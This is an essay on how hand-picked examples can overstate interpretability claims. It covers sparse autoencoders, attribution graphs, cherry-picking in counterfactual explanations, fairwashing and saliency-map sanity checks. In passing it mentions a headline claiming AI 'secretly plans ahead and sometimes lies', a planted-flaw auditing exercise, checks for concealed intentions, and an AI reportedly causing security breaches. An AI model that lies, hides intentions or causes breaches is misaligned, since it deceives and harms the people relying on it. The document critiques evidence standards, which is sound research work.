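# Hand-Picked Examples and Standards of Evidence for Commercial Interpretability Claims

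## Interpretability methods and the claims made from them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained model. A modern language model is a very large collection of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Because nobody writes the model's rules by hand, its developers can read every number in it and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers build tools to help explain such answers, and a few companies now sell these tools or services built on them. The startup Goodfire is the best funded of the companies discussed here.

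Most people encounter interpretability work through showcase examples, which are results chosen for being clear or striking, not at random. A showcase example can be genuine, but it supports some claims better than others, which is easy to forget when the example is vivid.

### What the tools show

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, combines them, and outputs a single number, its activation. In an image model one neuron may have a high activation whenever there is a car in the picture. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), describes a car neuron of this sort, which draws on wheel neurons active just below the car. (Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.)

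On the usual account, most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several seemingly unrelated things, such as legal citations, Korean text and recipes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to models having more concepts to represent than neurons.

So researchers look instead for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that they take to stand for one concept. A feature is usually spread over many neurons. Amodei mentions one labeled "genres of music that express discontent". A person or another AI system writes the label after reading the feature's top-activating examples (the inputs on which it responds most strongly) and describing what they seem to have in common.

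The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features at a time. Write *x* for the list of activations at one point in the model. The SAE approximates it as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction belonging to one feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature on the present input. Training pushes towards two things at once: an accurate copy of *x*, and nearly every *f* at zero. For a sentence about fog over San Francisco the result might be a few dozen non-zero entries out of millions, one of them for fog, one for the city, and some that nobody can name. Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion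 concepts or more, in which case that catalogue covers three per cent of them at best.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. In the simplest case, an engineer replaces the activity *x* with *x* + α*d*, where *d* is a feature's direction and α sets the strength of the change. Anthropic steered Claude using a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting "Golden Gate Claude" brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

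A saliency map is an image marking the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most for the model's output. Suppose a program labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia". To make one common kind of map, software computes how much the pneumonia score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the X-ray to match. The doctor sees a red patch over one lung, which shows a location but not what the program took that part of the lung to be.

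An attribution graph is a more ambitious method that diagrams which features influenced which others while a model answered one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In their graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer.

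The researchers first trained a substitute network, a relative of the SAE with 30 million features, to imitate the model's neurons. To produce the graph, they computed the influences among its features on this one prompt, discarded the weak influences, and grouped related features by hand under labels such as "Texas". The graph therefore describes the substitute, and what it implies about Claude is a hypothesis. To test the hypothesis, they suppressed the Texas features in the real model and switched on California ones, and the model answered Sacramento.

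### Four kinds of claim

People make four kinds of claim from displays like these, and each kind generally needs more evidence than the one before. Another case from Lindsey and colleagues illustrates all four. They asked the same model for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line.

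1. *This exists* (an existence claim). At least once, the model had a rhyme ready before it wrote the line.
2. *This is common* (a prevalence claim). The model usually has a rhyme ready before it writes the line.
3. *This is how the model works* (a mechanism claim). The model composes verse by settling on a rhyme and writing towards it.
4. *This tool is useful for a task* (a usefulness claim). Somebody who has the tool can, for example, catch a model planning something harmful more reliably than somebody who lacks it.

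One sound example is enough to support an existence claim, and this one looks sound. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added one for "green", the odds of the final word shifted, but only when they intervened at the line break. They describe their cases as "existence proofs", which seems right.

A prevalence claim needs a count over a defined population, with a denominator that includes the cases examined but not shown. Lindsey and colleagues report roughly that their graphs gave satisfying insight for a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they found planned-word features in half of the poems. The second figure is how often they found these features, which may differ from how often the model plans. As they point out, in the other half the model may not have planned, or the substitute network may have lacked the relevant features. The prompts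 were also ones the researchers had thought to try, a different population from the requests users send.

Mechanism claims are harder still to support, because they imply completeness. The described process must occur, and it must account for the behaviour better than the alternatives do. Even the Dallas case falls short of this on a strict reading, because Lindsey and colleagues found the two-step route through Texas operating alongside a shortcut. "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin" therefore describes only part of what happened. A method may also produce tidy explanations whatever it is applied to. Researchers check for this with a random baseline, running the same method on a randomised model, direction or label to see what score chance alone gives.

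The usefulness claim does not strictly depend on the claims before it, since a detector can work for reasons nobody understands. It needs a different kind of evidence that takes more work to gather: a task, a rival method, and ideally pre-specification, which means fixing the cases, measures and pass marks before seeing the results. A real feature can still perform worse than a simpler method. The programme notes for Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview with two Goodfire employees, list a discussion of why SAE features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained directly on raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent or personal data.

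In his essay, Amodei makes a modest claim for the usefulness of interpretability tools. One Anthropic team planted a flaw in a model and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively. That is encouraging, but Amodei gives no figure for how the teams would have fared without the tools, which is the comparison a buyer would want. He openly concedes, more generally, "a gap from abstract theory to practical value".

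### From one couplet to "how AI actually thinks"

Anthropic published the couplet and the Dallas prompt on 27 March 2025, in a paper and a launch post. The paper's evidence was a set of existence proofs that Lindsey and colleagues themselves called "undoubtedly a biased sample".

The title of Anthropic's post, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), makes a stronger claim. It is naturally read as a claim about mechanism, since someone who can trace a model's thoughts presumably knows how it works. The opening paragraphs add a claim about usefulness. Anthropic wrote that knowing how models think would help ensure that "they're doing what we intend them to". The conditional "would" is honest, but a hurried reader will miss it.

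Press coverage dropped the conditional. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* also states in its headline that AI "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies". The headline describes AI in general, but the planning features were found in one model, in about half of the poems.

Experts also simplify these results. Amodei writes that researchers can already use circuits (groups of interacting features) to see how a model reasons through problems. He gives planning for rhymes as an example and retells the Dallas case without the shortcut, though he adds that Anthropic has found only a small number of circuits, by a manual process. Lindsey and colleagues slightly overstate their own findings when they write in the paper's introduction that the model "routinely" uses several reasoning steps internally. This is a claim about how often this happens, but a few paragraphs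 later they warn that they cannot guarantee similar mechanisms beyond their examples. Each retelling reasonably shortens the one before without inventing results, but leaves out qualifications.

### Where the claims appear

The research paper is normally the fullest account a reader can get, but it typically omits the failed cases themselves. Even frank researchers tend to show each success in its own figure and summarize their failures in a percentage or a paragraph.

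A launch post summarizes the paper for people who will not read it. The summary usually omits the total number of cases examined first, then the comparison with other methods.

In an interactive demo the visitor does the typing, which makes it feel like stronger evidence than either, but the builder has chosen the model, the features on offer and often the range of strengths. On the Latent Space podcast, Goodfire steered Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, live, turning on a "Gen-Z slang" feature without breaking the model's ability to use software tools. That is a real engineering feat and good evidence that such steering is possible. But a demo of this kind leaves out the features that had no effect when turned up, or that made the output nonsense. Lindsey and colleagues likewise published an interface that lets readers explore their graphs in detail, but only for prompts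 the team selected.

Developers use interpretability differently in the safety reports they publish alongside new models. The notable result is often that the team examined the model's internals and found no sign of, say, concealed intentions. How reassuring this is depends on how hard the team looked and whether the tool would have detected the problem, and the reports often include little about either. Amodei has proposed that governments require companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, but not that governments require the tests themselves.

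Journalists mostly omit the conditions under which a result holds, and sometimes they also get the basics wrong. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) wrongly says that a language model consists of "code snippets called artificial neurons". A neuron is a small calculation whose behaviour depends on learned numbers. The difference matters because a reader who believes that models consist of code will assume that reading one is like reading a program.

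Sales pages, and funding announcements that double as sales pages, go straight to claims of usefulness. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* says the company's platform, Ember, offers "direct, programmable access" to a model's internal thoughts. Such pages seldom mention the cheaper method that the customer could have used, or the conditions in which the product fails. Vendors may well hold more careful views than their sales copy suggests. Goodfire's essay *On Optimism for Interpretability* states that "success is not guaranteed" and admits that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers can ultimately explain, but the funding announcement includes neither caveat.

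### The money, and the laboratories' own stake

Goodfire raised that $50 million in April 2025, and Anthropic took part. In *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*, lead investor Menlo Ventures calls this Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* puts Anthropic's share at $1 million but says it came through the Anthology Fund, which Anthropic and Menlo run together. Menlo places the fund's investment in an earlier round.

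Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, posted on 5 February 2026, announced a further $150 million in funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion. By November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* had reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for $5 billion or more, at least four times the February valuation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer, as OpenAI staff scrambled to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Altman took a particular interest in Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

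Goodfire reportedly said no, but it will still work inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, lists it as one of four outside assessors. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire therefore sells interpretability tools, assesses OpenAI's models and has OpenAI's chief rival as a shareholder.

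Anthropic, like the startups, needs interpretability to succeed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’* notes that Anthropic listed interpretability research among the uses of the $3.5 billion it raised in March 2025. Amodei's essay sets a public goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. It also openly states a commercial motive, which is that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage", especially in industries that place particular value on explaining decisions. Opaque models cannot enter markets such as mortgage assessment, where the law can require an explanation.

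Amodei also argues in the essay that export controls on chips could give interpretability research time to mature, and that it is too early for governments to mandate the tests. Both policy arguments depend on a judgement about how fast the field is moving, and Anthropic is one of the main producers of the evidence for that judgement.

Few people can check interpretability claims. Goodfire guessed in a 2025 essay that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers, concentrated in a handful of companies and academic laboratories. Many of those best able to judge a claim therefore work for an organisation whose money or reputation depends on the answer. That does not make them dishonest. Anthropic's own researchers reported the most deflating figure about attribution graphs, which is that they gave satisfying insight on roughly one prompt in four. But outsiders could hardly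 have produced that figure, since only the researchers knew which prompts they had tried.

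## How choosing examples changes what they prove

Suppose a team tries a new labelling method on 500 neurons and publishes the eight clearest results, all of them correctly labelled. A reader would still learn almost nothing about how often the method works.

### Eight neurons out of 500

A gallery of eight good examples doesn't show whether the method works on 90% of neurons or 10%, because the team could fill it in either case. The team would have about 450 good results to choose from at 90% and about 50 at 10%, where the chance of finding fewer than eight is about 5 in a thousand trillion. Even if the method worked on only 2% of neurons, the team could fill the gallery nearly four times in five.

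Now suppose the team instead draws eight neurons at random, and all eight turn out well. The probability of that is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 if the method works on 90% of neurons, and

0.1⁸ = 0.00000001 if it works on 10%.

The ratio between these two probabilities is the factor by which the result should shift a reader's odds. For the random draw it is about 43 million. For the gallery it is 1, to more than a dozen decimal places, so a reader who started at even odds should stay there. Yet the eight pictures could be the same pictures. (Eight is still a small sample. A method that works on 80% of neurons would pass the same test one time in six, so finer distinctions need more draws.)

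Stopping once there are enough good examples can obscure a method's success rate just as much. A team that inspects neurons until it finds eight clear ones will look at about nine on average if the method works on 90% of neurons, and about 80 if it works on 10%. Either way, the gallery shows eight clear neurons. Readers can't tell the two cases apart without knowing how many neurons the team inspected, which a gallery normally leaves out.

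Even a clear result can be due to luck. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 meaningless outputs happens to look meaningful. Then 500 tries on pure noise will produce about five such outputs on average, and at least one with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or just over 99%. In a catalogue the size of Anthropic's, with its 30 million features, the same rate would produce 300,000. Neuroscientists demonstrated the general problem in 2009 when they put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" brain activity, because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of places they had looked.

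*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) does the same with BERT, an older language model, after replacing everything the model had learned with random numbers. It used 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether the activity of each component in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Some components passed the usual threshold, which chance alone passes one time in twenty. A standard correction removes findings like these, but it requires the number of comparisons, so a reader who sees only the successes cannot apply it.

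Retesting on new inputs also helps. If each of the five lucky outputs has a 1 in 100 chance of looking meaningful again, a team should expect only 0.05 false positives to remain from its original 500 candidates. An existence claim can therefore be sound even after a search through hundreds of candidates, if someone retests the chosen one on data that played no part in choosing it.

### Selection without a gallery

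A team can publish every neuron it examined and still have selected its examples, for example by choosing which layer to examine. The BERT search covered every layer, and a paper that reported only the best one would leave out most of the search.

Choosing a threshold or colour scale is a way of selecting which results a single image shows. *Go Figure* (2025), a paper on brain imaging, uses the salmon study as its example. The study's only figure showed the results before correction and hid everything below the threshold. Many readers took away the wrong message, although the text repeated the right one throughout. *Go Figure* proposes fading weak results instead of hiding them, and also showing the image after correction.

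The choice of example texts can change which features appear most interpretable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied the common practice of having one language model describe each SAE feature and another score the description. They repeated the scoring with a new random draw of texts from the same collection. Average scores were stable across most conditions, but under three of the four scoring methods, the ten best features on each draw overlapped about as much as chance would predict, which is less than one shared feature among some 250. On that evidence, a list of "our ten most interpretable features" largely reflects which texts happened to be drawn. Filters can also reduce the number of features that are scored at all. Requiring ten activating examples per feature excluded 51% of the features in the larger of the study's two models.

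The choice of prompts can also change the result. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for the circuit (here a set of connections, not of features) that the small language model GPT-2 uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. Their sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost nothing with the circuits for the other. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that paraphrasing had a smaller effect. Their circuits had an average overlap of 0.80 across rewordings, where overlap means the shared connections divided by all the connections in either circuit. Resampling the data lowered the average to 0.56. The effect of wording probably depends on the task and on how much the wording changes.

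Méloux and colleagues also varied the search settings. In one small Llama model, two reasonable configurations gave circuits with nearly the same error, 0.19 and 0.20. One circuit had 28 connections and the other 10, and their overlap of 0.086 corresponds to three shared connections. A researcher could reasonably publish only the smaller circuit because it makes a tidier diagram, and readers would not know the other existed.

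Researchers also choose the metric. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies that tested parts of a model by altering its activity. They found that no two studies used the same procedure, and that small changes in procedure changed the scores considerably.

All of this can happen in good faith. *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured* (2019), a study of how analysts report their work, cites the statisticians Gelman and Loken's metaphor of a garden of forking paths, in which an analyst who makes a series of sensible choices based on the data can end up with a spurious finding as easily as one who deliberately tries everything.

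### A definition of cherry-picking

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) formally define cherry-picking, a term people mostly use as an accusation, in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for a model to decide otherwise. In the paper's opening example, Bob's model refuses Alice a loan, and Bob explains that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. That is true, but she would also have got it if she were a man. Bob has said that he prefers explanations that change as few features as possible, so by his own rule he should have given Alice the explanation about gender.

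The definition starts from the set of admissible explanations. For a person *x*, this set contains every explanation that the provider's models and methods would generate:

*E*(*x*) = { *A*(*f*, *x*) : *f* in the set of models, *A* in the set of methods }

Where a method involves chance, each random seed (the number that fixes how the chance falls out) counts as a separate method. A utility function *u*(*x*, *e*) then gives each explanation *e* a score, for example minus the number of features it changes. Sorting by that score, with a fixed rule for ties, gives every explanation a rank. An explanation is cherry-picked if

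rank(*e*) > 1,

that is, if it ranks below first under the stated rule. Motive does not come into it. Nor does truth, since Bob's answer was accurate. The definition does assume that the provider fixed the rule without regard to the outcome, and a dishonest provider will attack exactly that assumption.

In one example, a model refuses an applicant who is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. It would accept any of five altered versions of her application.

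| Candidate | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Rank by fewest changes | Distance | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | €28,000 | M | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| e2 | €30,000 | F | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| e3 | €26,000 | F | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| e4 | €35,000 | M | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| e5 | €30,000 | M | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

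If the rule is "fewest changes", e1 wins, and e1 reveals that gender matters. A lender who would rather keep that quiet can return e2 or e3, and is then cherry-picking. (Hinns and colleagues have the lender return e4 at this point, which must be a slip, because e4 changes gender too. Their next example uses e2 and e3.)

But suppose the lender looks at the five candidates first and announces a rule afterwards. The new rule is to choose the smallest overall distance, with income and age rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and a switch of gender or job type counted as 1. The distance for e3 is then √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.025, and for e1 it is √(0.3² + 1²) ≈ 1.044. So e3 has the smallest distance by about 0.02, and an auditor who checks it against the announced rule will find a perfect match. Distance is a standard criterion, and arguably a better one here than counting changes, which leaves three candidates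 tied. The lender has left out only the rule that actually guided the choice, a kind of concealment that Hinns and colleagues call *omittance*.

### What an auditor could detect

Hinns and colleagues consider three levels of access for an auditor. With full procedural access, the auditor gets the provider's stated models, methods and rule, with code and seeds, but nothing the provider chooses not to state. With partial access, some of this is missing, such as a seed or the model itself. With explanation-only access, the auditor has only the explanations, as when refused applicants pool their letters.

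The experiments used the Adult dataset, a set of US census records from which a model predicts whether somebody earns more than $50,000. For each person, DiCE, a program that produces counterfactuals, generated ten candidate explanations using ten seeds. The simulated provider secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

With full access, the auditor's success depended on the rule the provider claimed to follow. When the provider claimed to minimise distance, the auditor could catch him because his explanations were, on average, visibly worse than the best available. When he claimed to minimise the number of changed features, an auditor who checked only the first ten cases would have cleared him, since none showed a discrepancy, but eight of the first 100 did. The number of changed features is a coarse measure that produces many ties, so the provider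 can hide his preference by choosing among tied explanations.

To study partial access, Hinns and colleagues tried 50 seeds for the model and 50 for DiCE, running each choice with and without the ban on sensitive features, for a total of 200 runs, each averaged over the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, DiCE changed fewer features under the ban, even though the ban would be expected to make it change more. This happens because this version of DiCE swaps in values at random and stops at the first combination that works, so a narrower search sometimes finds one that changes fewer features. Switching to another version of DiCE changed the results more than changing seeds did. The effect an auditor is looking for is smaller than the ordinary variation in results.

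Detection is nearly impossible with explanations alone. If the provider might have used any model and any method, some combination could produce any explanation, so the auditor can rule nothing out. Hinns and colleagues find one narrow exception. If a lender claims to use a simple linear model, but the explanations imply that an income above 50,000 helps applicants of one gender and hurts those of the other, the claim is false, because a simple linear model can't reverse the effect of income by gender.

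The figures come from one dataset and one family of generators, so the rate of 25 in 100 may not hold elsewhere. A more general problem is that a single better candidate proves cherry-picking, but ruling it out requires checking every candidate. Rerunning the provider's code can show that the explanation could have come from the stated procedure, but not what else the provider tried. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust constraints set beforehand, such as declared seeds and rules agreed across an industry, more than detection afterwards.

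Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program that imitates a hidden model with simple lists of rules, 50 per run, from which a dishonest company could choose the one it liked. On the Adult data, the best list agreed with the hidden model in 90.8% of cases, but its gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions was 0.058, against 0.13 for the model itself. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such explanations also work on new cases and transfer to other models, which makes them harder to catch. Sometimes a company wouldn't need a special program. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that DiCE lets its user list the features that may appear in an explanation, so a user who leaves gender off the list will never see it in one. Honest users also have to choose between explanations.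 Of 25 data scientists whom Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. In a further study with 24 data scientists, 86% of responses showed that participants either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

### From loans to neurons and features

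Much of this applies to interpretability claims. The lender's candidates correspond to all the neurons, layers, prompts and settings that a team could have shown. Seeds matter here too, because SAEs trained on identical data with different seeds learn different features. A vendor can decide what counts as "clear" after seeing the results, just as the lender settled on distance. A customer who reproduces a published feature in a demo confirms that the feature exists but learns nothing about the ones the vendor left out.

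The definition of cherry-picking from Hinns and colleagues fits interpretability poorly because it depends on breaking a selection rule, as Bob did. A team that promises the eight clearest neurons of 500, and shows those eight, has not cherry-picked by this definition, but its gallery is still useless as evidence of how common clear neurons are. Interpretability teams often say openly that they are showing their best examples, and the trouble starts when somebody reads those examples as a claim about prevalence.

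Checking a single example is harder for features than for loans. Anyone with access to the lender's model can verify a counterfactual by changing the inputs and rerunning the model, but a feature's label is an interpretation and may be wrong even for the feature shown. Checking the rate is easier for features. Nobody can list every possible counterfactual, but anyone with access to a model can number its neurons and pick eight at random.

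*Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) uses an economic model to show what a reader can learn from an example that someone picked from many. A sender has a number of true anecdotes, each equal to the truth plus some random error, and passes on exactly one to a receiver, who acts on it. Both want the action to fit the truth, but the sender would like it shifted slightly in her favour. If she has many anecdotes, even this small difference leads her to send something close to the most extreme one, although she almost certainly has one very near the truth. The receiver knows this and corrects for it, so he is not misled on average. But extreme anecdotes vary widely, which makes his estimate less precise and hurts them both. If the sender can commit in advance to a way of choosing, she generally sends the most representative anecdote instead.

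That is a good argument for pre-specification, and it appeals to the vendor's own interest. It is optimistic, though, because the receiver in the model knows how many anecdotes the sender had. A customer looking at a vendor's gallery usually does not know how many examples the vendor chose from, and so cannot correct for the selection even on average.

### What selected examples are good for

Showcase examples are still worth publishing because they can support a claim that something exists. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) reported individual cells in a text-predicting network that kept track of line length, quotation marks or brackets, and their examples support the claim that such cells exist. A single bracket cell is also enough to refute the claim that these networks contain nothing a person could recognise.

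Selected examples are also useful for teaching, since a newcomer will understand what a feature is far sooner from the Golden Gate Bridge feature than from eight random ones, some of which nobody can name. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of the field, calls cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive" but accepts that chosen examples are useful as illustrations and for specific insights. It objects to judging a method by its best cases, and asks for tests on tasks that are chosen at random or for their difficulty. This distinction between illustrating a method and evaluating it seems right.

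Examples also suggest hypotheses, but researchers do not always test them. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) argues for hypotheses about how a network functions, which are stronger than proofs that something exists. For the bracket cell, the next step might be to switch it off and see whether the network fails to close brackets.

Hand-picked examples are sometimes typical. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that strongly activate one unit of an image network, then asked which of two new images would also activate it. People did slightly better on units that researchers had hand-picked as interpretable than on random units, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.59 with photographs as the guide, p = 0.18 with synthetic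 images). The experiment had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, and Borowski and colleagues had made the task as easy as they could. The result is still evidence against the assumption that hand-picked examples always make a network look more interpretable than it is. Borowski and colleagues could test that assumption only because they included random units.

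*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, includes random samples as well as hand-picked examples. The researchers inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by hand, then had Claude 3 Opus explain 100 of each and predict their activity on new text. On average, the features were significantly more interpretable than the neurons. This result supports a claim about the features in general, which a hand-picked example such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature could not do alone.

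## How selected saliency maps misled researchers

From about 2013, researchers published saliency maps as explanations of image classifiers and judged them largely by eye. In 2018, a simple test showed that some popular kinds of map hardly changed when experimenters replaced everything the classifier had learned with random numbers.

### Computing a saliency map

An image classifier takes in an image *x*, which is a list of pixel values, and gives a score to each class it knows. Let *S*(*x*) be the score for one class, say "dog". The simplest saliency map is the gradient of that score:

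*E*ᵢ(*x*) = ∂*S* / ∂*x*ᵢ

The gradient measures how fast the dog score changes with each pixel *i*. Backpropagation computes all these values in one pass, working backwards from the score through the network's layers.

A toy model that scores a two-pixel image as *S* = 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ has the gradient (3, −2). This gradient is the model's saliency map, and its values are the weights the model learned, so different weights would produce a different map. The relation is less direct in a deep network, but a map that explains the network should still depend on what the network learned.

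Gradient maps of real networks tend to look like static, and researchers developed several variants that look better. Guided backpropagation changes one step of the backward pass. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. The ordinary gradient passes back through such a unit only if the unit was active on this image. Guided backpropagation adds the condition that the gradient arriving from above must be positive:

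*R*(below) = *R*(above) if the unit was active and *R*(above) > 0; otherwise 0

An active unit that receives a gradient of −0.8 from the layer above would normally pass on −0.8, but here it passes on zero. The resulting maps have crisp outlines.

Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. Late in the network, each of many learned filters produces a small grid *A*ᵏ of its responses at different places in the image. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight and adds the grids up:

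αₖ = the average of ∂*S*/∂*A*ᵏ over the grid

map = max(0, α₁*A*¹ + α₂*A*² + …)

The Grad-CAM map looks like a soft coloured blob when stretched over the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, to show fine detail inside the blob.

Two other methods, gradient × input and integrated gradients, multiply the gradient by the image. Integrated gradients first averages the gradient over a series of images that fade in from a blank one.

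### Why researchers judged maps by eye

Saliency maps have no ground truth to check them against. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains that the evidence a model relies on is internal and need not lie where the labelled object is. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map will highlight the water, and a person judging the map will probably count it as a failure.

Researchers judged saliency methods by looking at the maps. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes the early testing as mostly qualitative, with a "non-negligible part of confirmation bias". When a map highlights a dog's face, the viewer is tempted to conclude both that the network relies on faces and that the method works, though one picture can't establish both. When a map highlights the carpet, the viewer can blame the network or the method, and can feel fairly justified in leaving the picture out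 of the paper.

Guided backpropagation does well when saliency maps are judged by appearance. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that its maps look more appealing than plain gradient maps, but there is no clear sense in which they are better.

### The 2018 randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found a way to test saliency methods without already knowing the correct explanations. If a map explains what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo later co-founded the interpretability company Guide Labs.

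Their main experiment used Inception v3, a widely used image classifier. They reset its last layer to random values and recomputed the saliency map for the same photograph. Then they reset the next block of layers as well, and continued down the network until no learned values remained after 17 stages. In a variant, they reset one layer at a time and left the others intact.

In a separate experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on pictures of handwritten digits and clothes, so that a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained small networks until they gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. Such a network has memorised arbitrary answers and does no better than guessing on new images.

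They compared maps of the same image mainly by Spearman rank correlation, which sorts the pixels of each map by importance and measures how well the two orders agree. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They computed it with and without the sign of each pixel's value, because a map can display either. For photographs they added two measures of visual likeness, one that compares small patches (the structural similarity index, or SSIM) and one that compares the directions of edges. To check the measures themselves, they compared gradient maps with pure noise, and all four measures, averaged over 50 images, were within 0.002 of zero.

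Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed substantially as randomization erased what the network had learned. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because, in every network and dataset tested, their maps stayed much the same however much of the network was random. For example, in a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the guided backpropagation maps from the trained version and a completely random version are "virtually indistinguishable".

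Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, a viewer could still make out the bird after several blocks of the network had been randomised. But the signed rank correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. The bird probably stayed visible because these methods multiply the image by a term based on gradients, so the bird tends to appear in the product even when that term is noise.

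The results with shuffled labels were less stark. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but they still marked most of the digit as important, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits. An analyst who saw only the guided backpropagation map could easily have accepted it.

Adebayo and colleagues also set the maps beside the output of an edge detector, a standard piece of image software that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector involves no model and no training, but its pictures look strikingly like guided backpropagation maps. For a network with a single layer, they could work out why. The layer slides a 3 × 3 filter over the image, and the gradient at a pixel is

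∂*S*/∂*x* = *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + … + *a*₉*w*₉

where the *w*'s are the filter's nine weights and each *a* is 1 if the unit at that neighbouring position is active and 0 if it isn't. In a flat patch of sky the same units are active everywhere, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the value changes with it. The edges therefore show up whether the weights are learned or random.

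NIPS reviewers raised some doubts about *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) before it was published. One argued that a single-layer network like the paper's is partly an edge detector, so edges in its explanation may be correct. Another noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps in the submitted version looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps next to them, which suggested a mistake. The test with shuffled labels was also questioned, because the details that help a network memorise an image may be the same ones that help it classify the image properly, in which case the map would not need to change.

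### What the critics disputed

Later critics mostly accepted the principle behind the tests and disputed how much the results proved.

A fairly narrow objection concerns the signs of the values in a saliency map. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) cite earlier work by Sundararajan and Taly showing that integrated gradients passes the randomization check if the comparison keeps the signs. This agrees with the split result from 2018, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to compare the maps with or without signs.

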